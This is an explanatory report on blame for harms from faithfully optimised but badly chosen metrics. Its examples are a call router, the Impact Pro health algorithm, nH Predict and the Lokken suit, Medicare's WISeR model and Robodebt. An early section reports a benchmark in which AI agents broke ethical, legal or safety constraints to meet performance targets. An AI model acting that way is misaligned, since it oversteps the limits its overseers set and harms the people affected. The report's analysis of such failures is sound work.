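# Who is to blame when an algorithm faithfully pursues a badly chosen organisational metric

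## How can a system work as designed and still do harm?

Organisations now leave many routine decisions to software, such as which patients get extra care, which benefit claims an investigator opens, what a courier earns for a delivery and which callers get to speak to a person. Someone has to tell the software what counts as a good result, and that usually means picking a number. If the number is a poor guide to what matters, the software can work without error and still hurt people. For example, an American health-care algorithm ranked patients by predicted cost and so underrated how ill some of them were. In such cases, looking for a bug, a bad sensor or a careless operator turns up nothing, and the question of blame shifts to whoever chose the number.

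### Objective, metric, proxy, optimizer

An *objective* is what people build or instruct a system to maximise, minimise or predict. A *metric* is a quantity that an organisation measures to judge success, and managers often turn it into the objective. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the organisation says it cares about. For example, the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, set out a plan for its telephone line in *Improve the National 800 Number Service* (2024). The goal was to "improve the customer experience by reducing the average speed of answer", to under 12 minutes. Customer experience is the purpose. The average speed of answer (a waiting time, despite the name) is both the proxy and the metric, and it becomes an objective once someone configures a phone system to reduce it.

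Organisations often substitute something they can measure for what they care about. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, lists clicks for what people like, test scores for good teaching and arrests for crime. Google treated hours spent on YouTube as a sign that viewers were happy. Chris Wiggins, writing for the Columbia Data Science Institute, describes how product managers start from a company goal such as revenue, translate it into a count of monthly users, and translate that into something a recommendation engine can raise, such as time spent in the app. Before a machine-learning system can "improve" with experience, a technologist has to decide how to measure improvement.

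An *optimizer* is any system, learned or rule-based, that selects actions or outputs to score well on an objective. Examples range from a three-line rule in a telephone switch to an AI agent, which is a language model that plans and acts over many steps. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) gave 12 models tasks tied to a performance indicator and counted how often they broke ethical, legal or safety constraints. The rates ran from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most of the models were at or above 25%. The 0.0% rate means that a target does not by itself force a capable optimizer to break rules.

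### A call router and a test

Suppose a company judges its call centre by mean handling time, the average length of the calls its staff take. One morning 100 people ring. Eighty have a simple question that takes 4 minutes, and 20 have a tangled one that takes 20. If the staff answer everybody, the mean is

(80 × 4 + 20 × 20) / 100 = 720 / 100 = 7.2 minutes.

The company then installs a router, software that decides where each call goes, and sets it to minimise mean handling time. Because the router cannot make anyone talk faster, it uses callers' accounts and menu choices to predict which calls will run long, then plays those callers a recorded message and disconnects them. With the 20 hard calls gone, the mean is 320 / 80 = 4 minutes. Managers see a 44% improvement, while the 20 callers who needed the most help go unserved.

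Dropping any call longer than the current mean lowers the mean, so each hard call dropped improves the score. Changing the metric may not help. If the company counts calls handled instead, dropping the hard calls still raises the score, because the 400 minutes they took are enough for another 100 easy ones.

The example is invented, but people do much the same without software. In 1999 the manager of an Israeli bank's call centre looked into why many calls lasted less than ten seconds and found that agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest. Pay schemes that reward short average talk time often lead agents to do this.

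This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000) traces that wording back through Keith Hoskin to the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original point about British monetary policy in 1975. Mean handling time may have been a fair sign of an efficient service before it became a target, but once the router acts on it, it mostly reflects who got cut off. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, think the danger is general because optimising a given metric is central to most AI methods.

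The *accuracy test*, a term coined for this report, checks one harm at a time to see whether it would remain if the system met its objective perfectly. If it would, better engineering will not help and the objective needs examining. Otherwise, something other than the objective went wrong.

In this case, more accurate predictions make the harm worse. Suppose the router spots only 15 of the 20 hard calls. The other five get through, and the mean is (320 + 100) / 85, or about 4.9 minutes. If engineers then perfect the predictor, the mean falls to 4 minutes and the router cuts off those five callers too.

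Other failures give a no:

- *Malfunction* is a failure to do what the designers designed the system to do. A software fault might cut off every tenth easy call.
- Misuse means that someone turns a working system to a purpose nobody approved. A supervisor might block a neighbour's simple enquiries out of spite.
- With poor data, the records misdescribe the world. If one office's clock kept running after callers hung up, the router would take that office's short calls for long ones and drop them.

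A router that met its objective perfectly would have put all of these easy callers through. The remedies are also familiar, such as a patch, an access control or a cleaner log.

The accounting software Horizon is the standard British example of malfunction. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that its bugs produced illusory losses in branch accounts, and that many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted after the Post Office and other prosecutors insisted the data were reliable. If Horizon had met its objective of keeping correct accounts, there would have been no false losses to prosecute.

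Poor data and a bad objective are harder to tell apart in practice. Thomas describes researchers who looked for the entries in a medical record that best predict a stroke, and found accidental injuries and colonoscopies among them. Their data recorded which patients had reached a doctor, had the tests and received a billing code for stroke, rather than which patients had had a stroke. Even a perfect predictor of that billing code would pick out people who use a lot of health care, so by the accuracy test the problem is what the researchers had the model predict, not the quality of the data.

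For this test, the "objective" has to mean the one people actually gave the system, whatever they hoped it would achieve. Otherwise, a company could always reply that its real objective was good service, and that a router which drops callers failed at it. Every bad objective would then count as a malfunction, and responsibility would shift from the manager who picked the metric to the engineer who built what the manager ordered. Where nobody wrote the objective down, there may be real disagreement about what it was.

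AI researchers draw a similar boundary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "specification" to mean conveying to a machine-learning system what its designers want. The accuracy test is closest to a definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. An objective is "outer aligned" if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, has aims that fit human interests. That is a much more demanding question than whether one particular harm would persist. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger also distinguished the score on which developers train a model from the objective that the model learns to follow internally. If the two differ and someone gets hurt, the case counts as a malfunction here, because the developers did not get the optimizer they designed.

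### Badly chosen for whom?

The router's objective is bad for 20 callers. Whether it is bad for the company depends on what the company wanted.

If the managers wanted customers served and took short calls as a sign of it, they chose a *mistaken proxy*, a metric that fails the purpose of the organisation that chose it. If they wanted a smaller wage bill and expected the hard callers to give up, they chose a *self-serving objective*, a metric that serves the organisation's purpose at other people's expense. They have a financial motive. According to Gans (2014), managers of large call centres argue that a one-second change in the average call can change operating costs by millions of dollars a year.

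Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make nearly the same distinction. A system has "direct alignment" if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, and "social alignment" if its goals also account for the welfare of everyone it affects. They give an example of each failure. Ted builds a tool to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data because he wants no racial bias, but the system infers race from names, addresses and schools. It fails direct alignment because it doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on. His system fails social alignment because it achieves the goal he gave it at the expense of other people.

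Whether the metric was a mistaken proxy or a self-serving objective changes what the person who chose it did wrong. Choosing a mistaken proxy is careless if nobody asked the obvious question, ran a trial or read the complaints, but it may be no fault at all if the harm was hard to foresee. With a self-serving objective, the people in charge either foresaw the harm and did not mind, which is indifference, or wanted it as the means to their end, which is intent. Mark's case suggests that the kind of fault can change over time. He may have been only careless at first, but he can no longer claim that once he knows what the model does and leaves it running.

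An organisation that chose a harmful metric by mistake has its own reasons to fix it once someone points out the problem, but one that profits from the harm does not. For such conflicts, Korinek and Balwit look to outside pressure from norms, law and markets.

It can be hard to tell from outside which kind a case is. In December 2025 the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General published an audit, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The auditors recalculated the published telephone figures and found them accurate, and the agency repeated this finding in a press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). The auditors also explained how the agency computes the average speed of answer. A caller who accepts the first offer of a callback counts as having waited zero minutes,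 however long the callback takes. The wait times also exclude about 25 million calls that ended without service.

The headline average for the year was 15.9 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), while callers who stayed on the line waited 59 minutes on average and callers who chose a callback waited an hour and 51 minutes. The gap is mostly weighting. Staff answered 9.3 million calls from people who held on, and 23.8 million callers received a callback. Give the callbacks a wait of zero and the combined average is about 17 minutes, close to the official figure. Give them their real wait and it is about 96 minutes. (Waiting at home for the phone to ring is less of a burden than holding, so the larger figure overstates the misery somewhat.)

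The audit does not settle whether the metric was a mistaken proxy or a self-serving one, because the auditors checked the calculations but not the motive. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had requested the audit, accused the commissioner of lying about wait times to cover up bad service. The commissioner had told lawmakers that the agency changed its published metrics so as not to discourage people from calling. The auditors also found that service had improved, with 65% more callers served than the year before and shorter waits on hold by the end of the year. The case is good evidence that a correct number can badly misdescribe what callers go through, but it does not establish that anybody ran the phone lines to make the average look better.

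Sometimes an organisation treats a metric as the goal itself, with no further purpose behind it. Wiggins sees an example in a leaked 2016 memo, in which Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, called anything that connects more people more often "de facto good". A company that thinks this way has no standard of its own for judging the metric, so any objection has to come from the people it affects.

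### Causing, deserving blame, answering and paying

Korinek and Balwit call whoever creates, runs and controls a system the "operator", though they acknowledge that these could be different parties. Assigning blame requires separate names for them. In the router case, the *metric-setter* is the operations director who approved mean handling time as the target. The *developer* is the firm that built the router, and the *deployer* is the company that uses it on its callers. The *front-line user* is the agent or shift supervisor who works with it daily, and the *affected person* is the caller. The same party can hold several of these roles, and a role can pass through several people, which is part of what philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Social Security auditors, for example, learned that the choice of published phone metrics had followed the views of the agency's changing leadership,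 which included five commissioners or acting commissioners in a single financial year.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) excludes AI systems, and therefore the router, from moral and legal responsibility, because no legal system treats them as persons and they cannot choose to act otherwise.

Porter and colleagues then distinguish causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, a division they take from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. For harms that come from an objective, it is most useful to separate causing the harm from being blameworthy for it, having to account for it and having to pay for it.

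Causation is the easiest to establish. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. A target of low handling time, a working predictor, the power to drop calls and a caller with a hard problem are together enough to leave that caller unserved. If any one of them were missing, the rest would not be enough. By this test, the director, the developer and the company all helped cause the harm, but so did the caller's complicated question, so causation alone does little to settle who is to blame.

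How much blame a person bears depends on what they knew or should have known, and on what they could have done about it. An agent who notices that the hard calls have stopped coming but cannot change the router's settings bears little blame, while a director who notices the same thing and keeps the target bears a good deal.

Being accountable for a harm means owing an explanation to the people it affected. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) quotes, treats this as part of moral responsibility, as the question of who is answerable. But a person can owe an explanation without being morally responsible for the harm. For example, a director who took over last week owes the callers an explanation for a metric that someone else chose, because the duty comes with the post.

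Legal liability can include compensation, court orders and punishment, according to *What's my role?* (2024). Porter and colleagues treat causing a harm as a necessary condition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* allows for vicarious responsibility, where someone answers for a harm without having contributed to it, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. The company might therefore owe the 20 callers money for an employee's mistake that its owners had no part in. The director might deserve serious blame even where the law gives the callers no claim.

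## Who answered when health-care algorithms predicted cost and length of stay?

The algorithm that ranked American patients by predicted cost is unusually well documented, because researchers had its inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later health records. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial product that health systems use to pick patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments, but they are expensive and places are limited. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

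### A score that was right about cost

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. They included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. A score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme for them.

The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. The two groups should have been about equally ill if the score tracked need, but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, higher blood pressure, more kidney failure and more anaemia than White patients with the same score. Based on estimates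 from earlier research, the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30% difference in deaths from all causes.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. They replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated the swap until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

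The developer had left race out of the inputs. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year, and it did this well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so equal predicted spending did not mean equal illness. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on two kinds of cause. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor, even when insured, because of transport, work or child care. Race also affects care directly, through patients' trust in doctors and doctors' perceptions of patients.

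An invented example shows why better prediction would not have helped. Suppose care for each illness costs $2,000 a year in group A and $1,600 in group B, and the programme admits anyone whose predicted cost reaches $10,000. A patient in group A gets in with

10,000 / 2,000 = 5 illnesses,

while a patient in group B needs

10,000 / 1,600 = 6.25 illnesses,

which in practice means seven. Someone in group B with six illnesses costs $9,600 and stays out, while a healthier person in group A gets in. All of these predictions are exactly right. A sloppier model would sometimes overestimate the cost of a group B patient with six illnesses and let that person in by mistake, but a perfect one never would. By the accuracy test, then, the harm comes from the objective.

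A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), uses it as an example of a device that is meant to measure the right quantity but does so poorly in Black patients. Making it more accurate would remove the harm. In their work with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer and colleagues found algorithms built to predict the wrong quantity far more often than algorithms that predicted the right one poorly.

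Cases where a model predicts the wrong quantity are also easier to overlook. An analyst who checked this model in the usual way, by comparing predicted with actual cost in each racial group, would have passed it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describe the use of mismeasured proxies as a separate mechanism of bias that is harder to detect than others. To find it, someone must specify what the score is supposed to represent and then test the score against that.

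### Changing the target

The researchers next trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and varied only what each one predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

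| Model trained to predict | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, but the model captured less of total spending. Whether that matters depends on what the programme is for.

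Total cost was a mistaken proxy even for a hospital that cared only about saving money, at least on the data from the hospital studied. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the evidence is that these programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency care and hospital admission, rather than cutting costs across the board, and that they increase spending on things like primary care. Such a hospital would therefore do better to predict avoidable cost. The model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5% of that spending, against 18.7% for the total-cost model.

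None of the new models came near the 46.5% from the simulation, partly because the simulation swapped patients according to how ill they turned out to be, which a real model has to predict a year ahead. The 46.5% is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what a new product would achieve.

The researchers contacted the developer only after they had finished their analysis. The developer repeated it on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the developer then changed only the model's target, to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers took no payment for this work and planned to continue it with the developer on a version for release.

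This response is creditable, and it bears on fault because it shows that a better target was available, using data the developer already had and methods it already used. A claimant in a product liability case would call that a reasonable alternative design. It does not follow that the developer should have thought of it in advance.

### Whose choice was it?

The developer chose to predict cost, which Obermeyer and colleagues describe as reasonable on its face. The programmes exist partly to save money, and nearly everyone else made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar tools. The hospitals that bought the product also had a financial interest. *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, carried by Government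 Technology, reports the researchers' explanation that hospitals adopted such software to handle new contracts under which they share the risk of high spending with the insurer.

The people using a score may not know what it predicts. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues describe a typical conversation in which an auditor asks the head of a population health team which variable the team's "risk engine" predicts. The team leader, a little puzzled, replies that it predicts risk. The auditor learns from the developer's promotional material that it predicts next year's medical costs.

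The cost forecast became harmful when hospitals used it to decide who was sick enough for extra help. A finance department could have used the same forecast to plan next year's budget without leaving any patient worse off. Choosing the objective therefore took two steps, one by the developer and one by the hospital, and a professional standard made both seem ordinary.

Optum, the UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that sells the product as Impact Pro, defended itself by separating the model's accuracy from how hospitals used it. UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", as Government Technology reported. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* includes a fuller statement, in which Optum called both the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions "misleading". Optum said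 that cost was only one of many elements hospitals should use to select patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

The first half of this reply is true but does not help much. Nobody had accused the model of predicting cost badly, and the bias was so consistent because the predictions were accurate. "Designed to predict cost" also doesn't match the product's stated goal, which, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, was to predict complex health needs so that hospitals could target help. A company that sells a cost forecast as a guide to need shares responsibility for substituting one for the other.

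The second half of the reply can be checked against the researchers' records of who entered the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. So the doctors' judgment, which Optum described as the main safeguard, corrected very little. Some of that may be due to administrative rules on who could join. But the doctors worked from a list that the score had already narrowed, and they could not help patients who were not on it.

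In the slides for his talk *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, Mullainathan (2021) claims that in every AI failure he knows of, "the algorithm did exactly what it was asked to do". He says the bugs are in the data, where a variable means something other than what people think it means, and he gives the job of debugging to "those who know the data" rather than to the data scientist. That is a sensible way to organise the work, but it is hard to assign blame that way here because the knowledge was split. The developer knew that the model predicted cost, while the hospital was better placed to know which of its patients went without care. Research on lower spending for Black patients had been available for at least two decades, so neither could claim that the information did not exist.

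*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) attributes the failure to three groups: data scientists who may not have seen what a cost proxy would do, ethics and compliance teams who may not have known how to audit it, and clinicians who may not have realised that a low score could reflect years of undertreatment. This seems too generous to the executives who bought the tool and decided what a high score would entitle a patient to. The paper leaves them off the list, though they had far more control over the outcome than a clinician reading a score.

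Obermeyer and his co-authors have since taken a harder line. In *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, published by the Brookings Institution, they observe that the makers, purchasers, regulators and people affected all missed the bias. They argue that an organisation can no longer reasonably be unaware that such bias is possible, and that negligence consists in "not doing the work to find, mitigate, and prevent it". By that standard, a hospital that buys a cost-based tool today and asks no questions would be negligent, but it is less clear that one that did so in 2013, when cost was the industry's normal measure, was negligent too.

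### Letters from regulators

The published study did not name the product or its maker. Eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment for Scientific American's article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

On October 25, 2019, the heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth, the developer of Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They described the algorithm's results as unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, from Fierce Healthcare. This wording reflects the legal standard of disparate impact, under which a regulator does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. That standard suits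 a case like this one, where the developer intended to predict spending.

In December 2019 two US senators, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker, sent questions to the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that runs Medicare and five large health companies, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, published by Wyden's office. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approached the deployers instead. In August 2022 he wrote to 30 hospital chief executives as the first step in an inquiry into commercial health-care algorithms. He asked each hospital for a list of the decision tools it used, according to the California Hospital Association's summary for its members. The fact that he had to ask suggests that no public body held such a list. Bonta won that November's election and still counted the inquiry among his aims, KFF Health News reported in *After Election Win,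 California's AG Turns to Investigating Hospital Algorithms*.

A letter of inquiry does not establish wrongdoing, and no fine, judgment or settlement against the developer or a hospital over Impact Pro appears to have become public. No patient appears to have received compensation. Patients would have struggled to sue in any case, because those whom the score ranked too low would not have known that it existed, or that equally ill patients had higher scores. The federal government has since addressed such tools directly, in a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act.

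Some health-care algorithms still use cost as a target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) describes care-management algorithms, in the present tense, as often designed to predict future medical spending. This is thin evidence of how many hospitals still use them, and nobody seems to have published a count. Researchers keep finding racial differences among patients ranked by predicted cost. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* applied a new statistical measure of how far two groups of patients differ. Among the patients ranked as highest risk, Black and White patients differed clearly when the ranking used predicted cost, but not when it used predicted chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the racial differences remained significant even with the better target.

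### From cost to length of stay

Hospitals and insurers also predict how long a patient will stay. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) describes a hospital algorithm meant to free up beds by predicting who would go home soonest, so that case managers could concentrate on those patients and speed up their discharge. The model learned that people from poorer postcodes tend to stay longer, which would have steered case managers away from them. Somebody asked what would happen once staff acted on the predictions, which nobody had done with Impact Pro, and the hospital dropped the project before using it on any patients.

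The most disputed length-of-stay tool in American health care is nH Predict, which belongs to NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary since renamed. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public insurance scheme for older Americans. When a member leaves hospital too weak to go home, the plan may pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides rehabilitation. nH Predict uses the records of past patients to estimate how many days the member will need.

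Ross and Herman, who investigated these tools for the health news outlet STAT, describe an industry that grew up in a decade to predict when Medicare Advantage patients could leave care. The predictions became so central that insurers, including UnitedHealth, Elevance, Cigna and CVS Health, started buying the firms that made them. In the Impact Pro case, the developer and the hospital could each blame the other, but here one corporate group builds the tool, uses it and pays for the care.

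STAT's investigation found that UnitedHealth pressed its clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the nH Predict algorithm projected, a target it reportedly set for 2023. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Both claims could be true, because a target can lead employees to treat a forecast as a rule even if the software itself doesn't decide coverage.

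Suppose the tool predicts 20 days for each of ten patients and is exactly right on average, because five need 15 days and five need 25. The forecast is excellent for deciding how many beds to book. A manager then tells staff that every stay must end within 1% of the prediction. One per cent of 20 days is about five hours, so the only way to comply is to discharge all ten patients on day 20. The five who need 25 days go home five days early. The five who need 15 stay five days too long, which wastes money but harms them less.

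The manager might apply the target to each employee's average instead. An employee with the ten patients above could then meet it without cutting anyone short. But a colleague who happens to get seven slow recoverers and three quick ones has patients who need

(7 × 25 + 3 × 15) / 10 = 22 days

on average, and the target allows 20.2. That colleague has to take 18 days of care away from somebody, or explain the miss at the next performance review.

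Such a target also makes the tool's mistakes hard to see. If all ten patients leave on day 20, the records show ten correct predictions. Anyone who used those records to evaluate the tool or train the next version would conclude that it worked very well.

The accuracy test gives a less clear answer here than it did for Impact Pro. The staff target fails even when met, since employees who hit 1% perfectly would still send slow recoverers home early. For the forecast, the answer depends on what the tool predicts. The 1% target would be harmless if the tool perfectly predicted what each patient needs, but not if it perfectly predicted how long similar patients stayed in the past, because past stays may partly reflect what insurers were willing to pay for. STAT also reported that the predictions were flawed, since past patients never match a new one exactly in health or living situation. If the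 reporting is right, the imperfect forecast and the bad target made each other worse.

### The Lokken lawsuit

The families of several patients sued in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth and NaviHealth used nH Predict to deny care that the patients' insurance agreements promised. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota described the state of the dispute in its order of March 9, 2026, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026).

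The surviving claims are narrower than the public argument about AI. Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the families' state-law claims, but he let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. They survived because they rest on UnitedHealth's own documents, in which the company told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on claims. If software made those decisions instead, the company broke that promise, and a court can decide that without ruling on what Medicare ought to cover.

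This theory addresses the objective only indirectly, because it concerns who made the decision more than what the decision-maker was trying to achieve. Suppose a physician reviewed every file and cut each stay to the predicted length because a manager had set a 1% target. The company could argue that a physician had decided, as it had promised in the documents. The families would probably have to reply that a doctor who always follows the prediction is not deciding anything, or rely instead on the duty of good faith.

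For that reason the fight over discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, matters a good deal. UnitedHealth had asked to begin with a single question, whether it used nH Predict in place of physicians in the cases of the named patients. The court refused, and in March it ordered the company to produce much more:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions, along with the names of the people who designed and approved it;
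- documents on the purchase of NaviHealth as a way to handle claims for care after hospital, and on any savings the company projected;
- records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about such care, back to November 2017;
- the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board on the tool, and the names of its members.

The court withheld the source code, the underlying data and rules, and the medical guidelines the tool is based on. It also refused a request for the company's overall revenue and profits.

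If the families' account is right, they have lost little by not getting the code. Code can show whether a program does what its designers intended, and nobody disputes that nH Predict produces estimates of length of stay. The dispute is over what managers told people to do with those estimates, and evidence of that would appear in targets, bonus plans, savings forecasts and emails. The order also covers the names of the people who approved the tool. Impact Pro's critics never obtained the equivalent names.

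UnitedHealth objected that its "normal business activities of profit maximization" cannot show bad faith. The objection has some merit, because every insurer gains when a stay is shorter, and many shorter stays are good for the patient too. A forecast of savings may mean only that the company expected to cut days nobody needed. If a profit motive were enough to prove bad faith, no commercial insurer could ever deny a claim in good faith. But a plan that projects savings, together with a staff target that leaves no room for patients who recover slowly, would be stronger evidence of the company's intentions than a profit motive alone. That evidence would help distinguish a mistaken proxy from a self-serving objective. The court treated projected savings on these claims as directly relevant, but it did not decide whether seeking them was wrongful.

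The court also cited a US Senate investigation from October 2024. According to the court's summary, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care claims more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the families' case, but a higher denial rate alone does not prove that the algorithm caused the denials or that the patients needed the care. The families still have to prove their allegation that the denials lacked proper justification.

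As of the March order, no court had found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage, that the 1% target deprived a patient of necessary care, or that UnitedHealth broke a contract. The company objected that some of the families' requests for evidence rested on the "faulty premise" that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and the court left that question for later. The case was still only a proposed class action, although the court allowed discovery on behalf of the whole proposed class. Humana, another large insurer that has used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

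### Paying reviewers from the savings

In Lokken, the families have to find evidence linking money to denials, but Medicare has written such a link into the terms of one of its own programmes. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model was due to start in six states in January 2026. It applies to traditional Medicare, where prior approval had been rare. Technology companies use AI and human reviewers to check requests for selected treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and certain nerve-stimulator implants. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews avert. The terms also require a licensed clinician to confirm any refusal and tie payment to measures of quality.

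Averted spending is a proxy for averted waste, but it also includes money saved by refusing useful care. Suppose a company earns a hypothetical 10% of the spending it averts and receives two requests for $10,000 procedures, one pointless and one necessary. Refusing either earns it $1,000, so the fee alone gives the company no reason to distinguish between them. That reason has to come from quality measures, the clinician's conscience, or appeals, which only work if patients and doctors bring them. If one wrongful refusal in five ends in a successful appeal that cancels the fee, a wrongful refusal still earns the company $800 on average.

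Mullainathan has evidence from another part of medicine that cutting care doesn't cut only waste. He and his colleagues trained a model to predict which emergency patients would test positive for a recent heart attack. Among tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk, 1.8% had a positive result, so most of those tests were wasted. Among tested patients in the highest tenth, 52% did, yet doctors had left 57% of all patients in that group untested. Patients who happened to arrive on a shift that tested less received fewer wasteful tests, but also fewer valuable ones. A reviewer paid a share of all averted spending would have earned money from both reductions.

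A federal agency set the metric for WISeR by choosing the payment rule, which it published before the first review. It therefore cannot claim later, as hospitals could about Impact Pro, that it did not know what the contractors had an incentive to make their systems do.

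## Who answered when benefit agencies automated the search for fraud and debt?

Governments have also built software to deliver savings they had promised themselves. Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits, did so in 2015 with a scheme known as Robodebt. It used tax records to claim money back from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. Many of them owed nothing, and the scheme had no proper legal basis. The public record is unusually full because a Royal Commission (a public inquiry with power to compel evidence) examined Robodebt in 2022 and 2023, and an anti-corruption agency later questioned many of the same officials.

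Robodebt was a fixed rule that a clerk with a calculator could have followed. It was not trained on data, so nobody could blame a model for learning something its makers never intended.

### How averaging produced a debt

Australian law bases each fortnight's benefit on what the recipient earned in that fortnight, so that support arrives when people need it. But employers gave the tax office only a total for the year or for a period of employment. The Department of Human Services had long compared the two sets of figures and treated a mismatch as a reason to review the recipient's file. A compliance officer would then contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

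The law blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's account of what changed. Software now compared the figures and directed recipients to explain any gap online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly across the fortnights of the period. It recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit.

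Take a casual worker who has no shifts from July to December. She claims benefit for those 13 fortnights and correctly reports earning nothing. From January to June she earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Suppose, to keep the rates simple, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, that a recipient can earn $100 before it shrinks, and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. She was entitled to the full $500 every time. But her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and the software spreads it out:

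26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight.

On that income, her benefit would have been

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50.

The software calculates that DHS overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all. A 10% penalty, which DHS called a "recovery fee", brings the bill to $6,435. Her reports, her employer's figure and the software's arithmetic were all correct.

She could have avoided this by producing payslips, but the reviews went back as far as five years, and DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. If she logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned $26,000 that year, the system still averaged her income.

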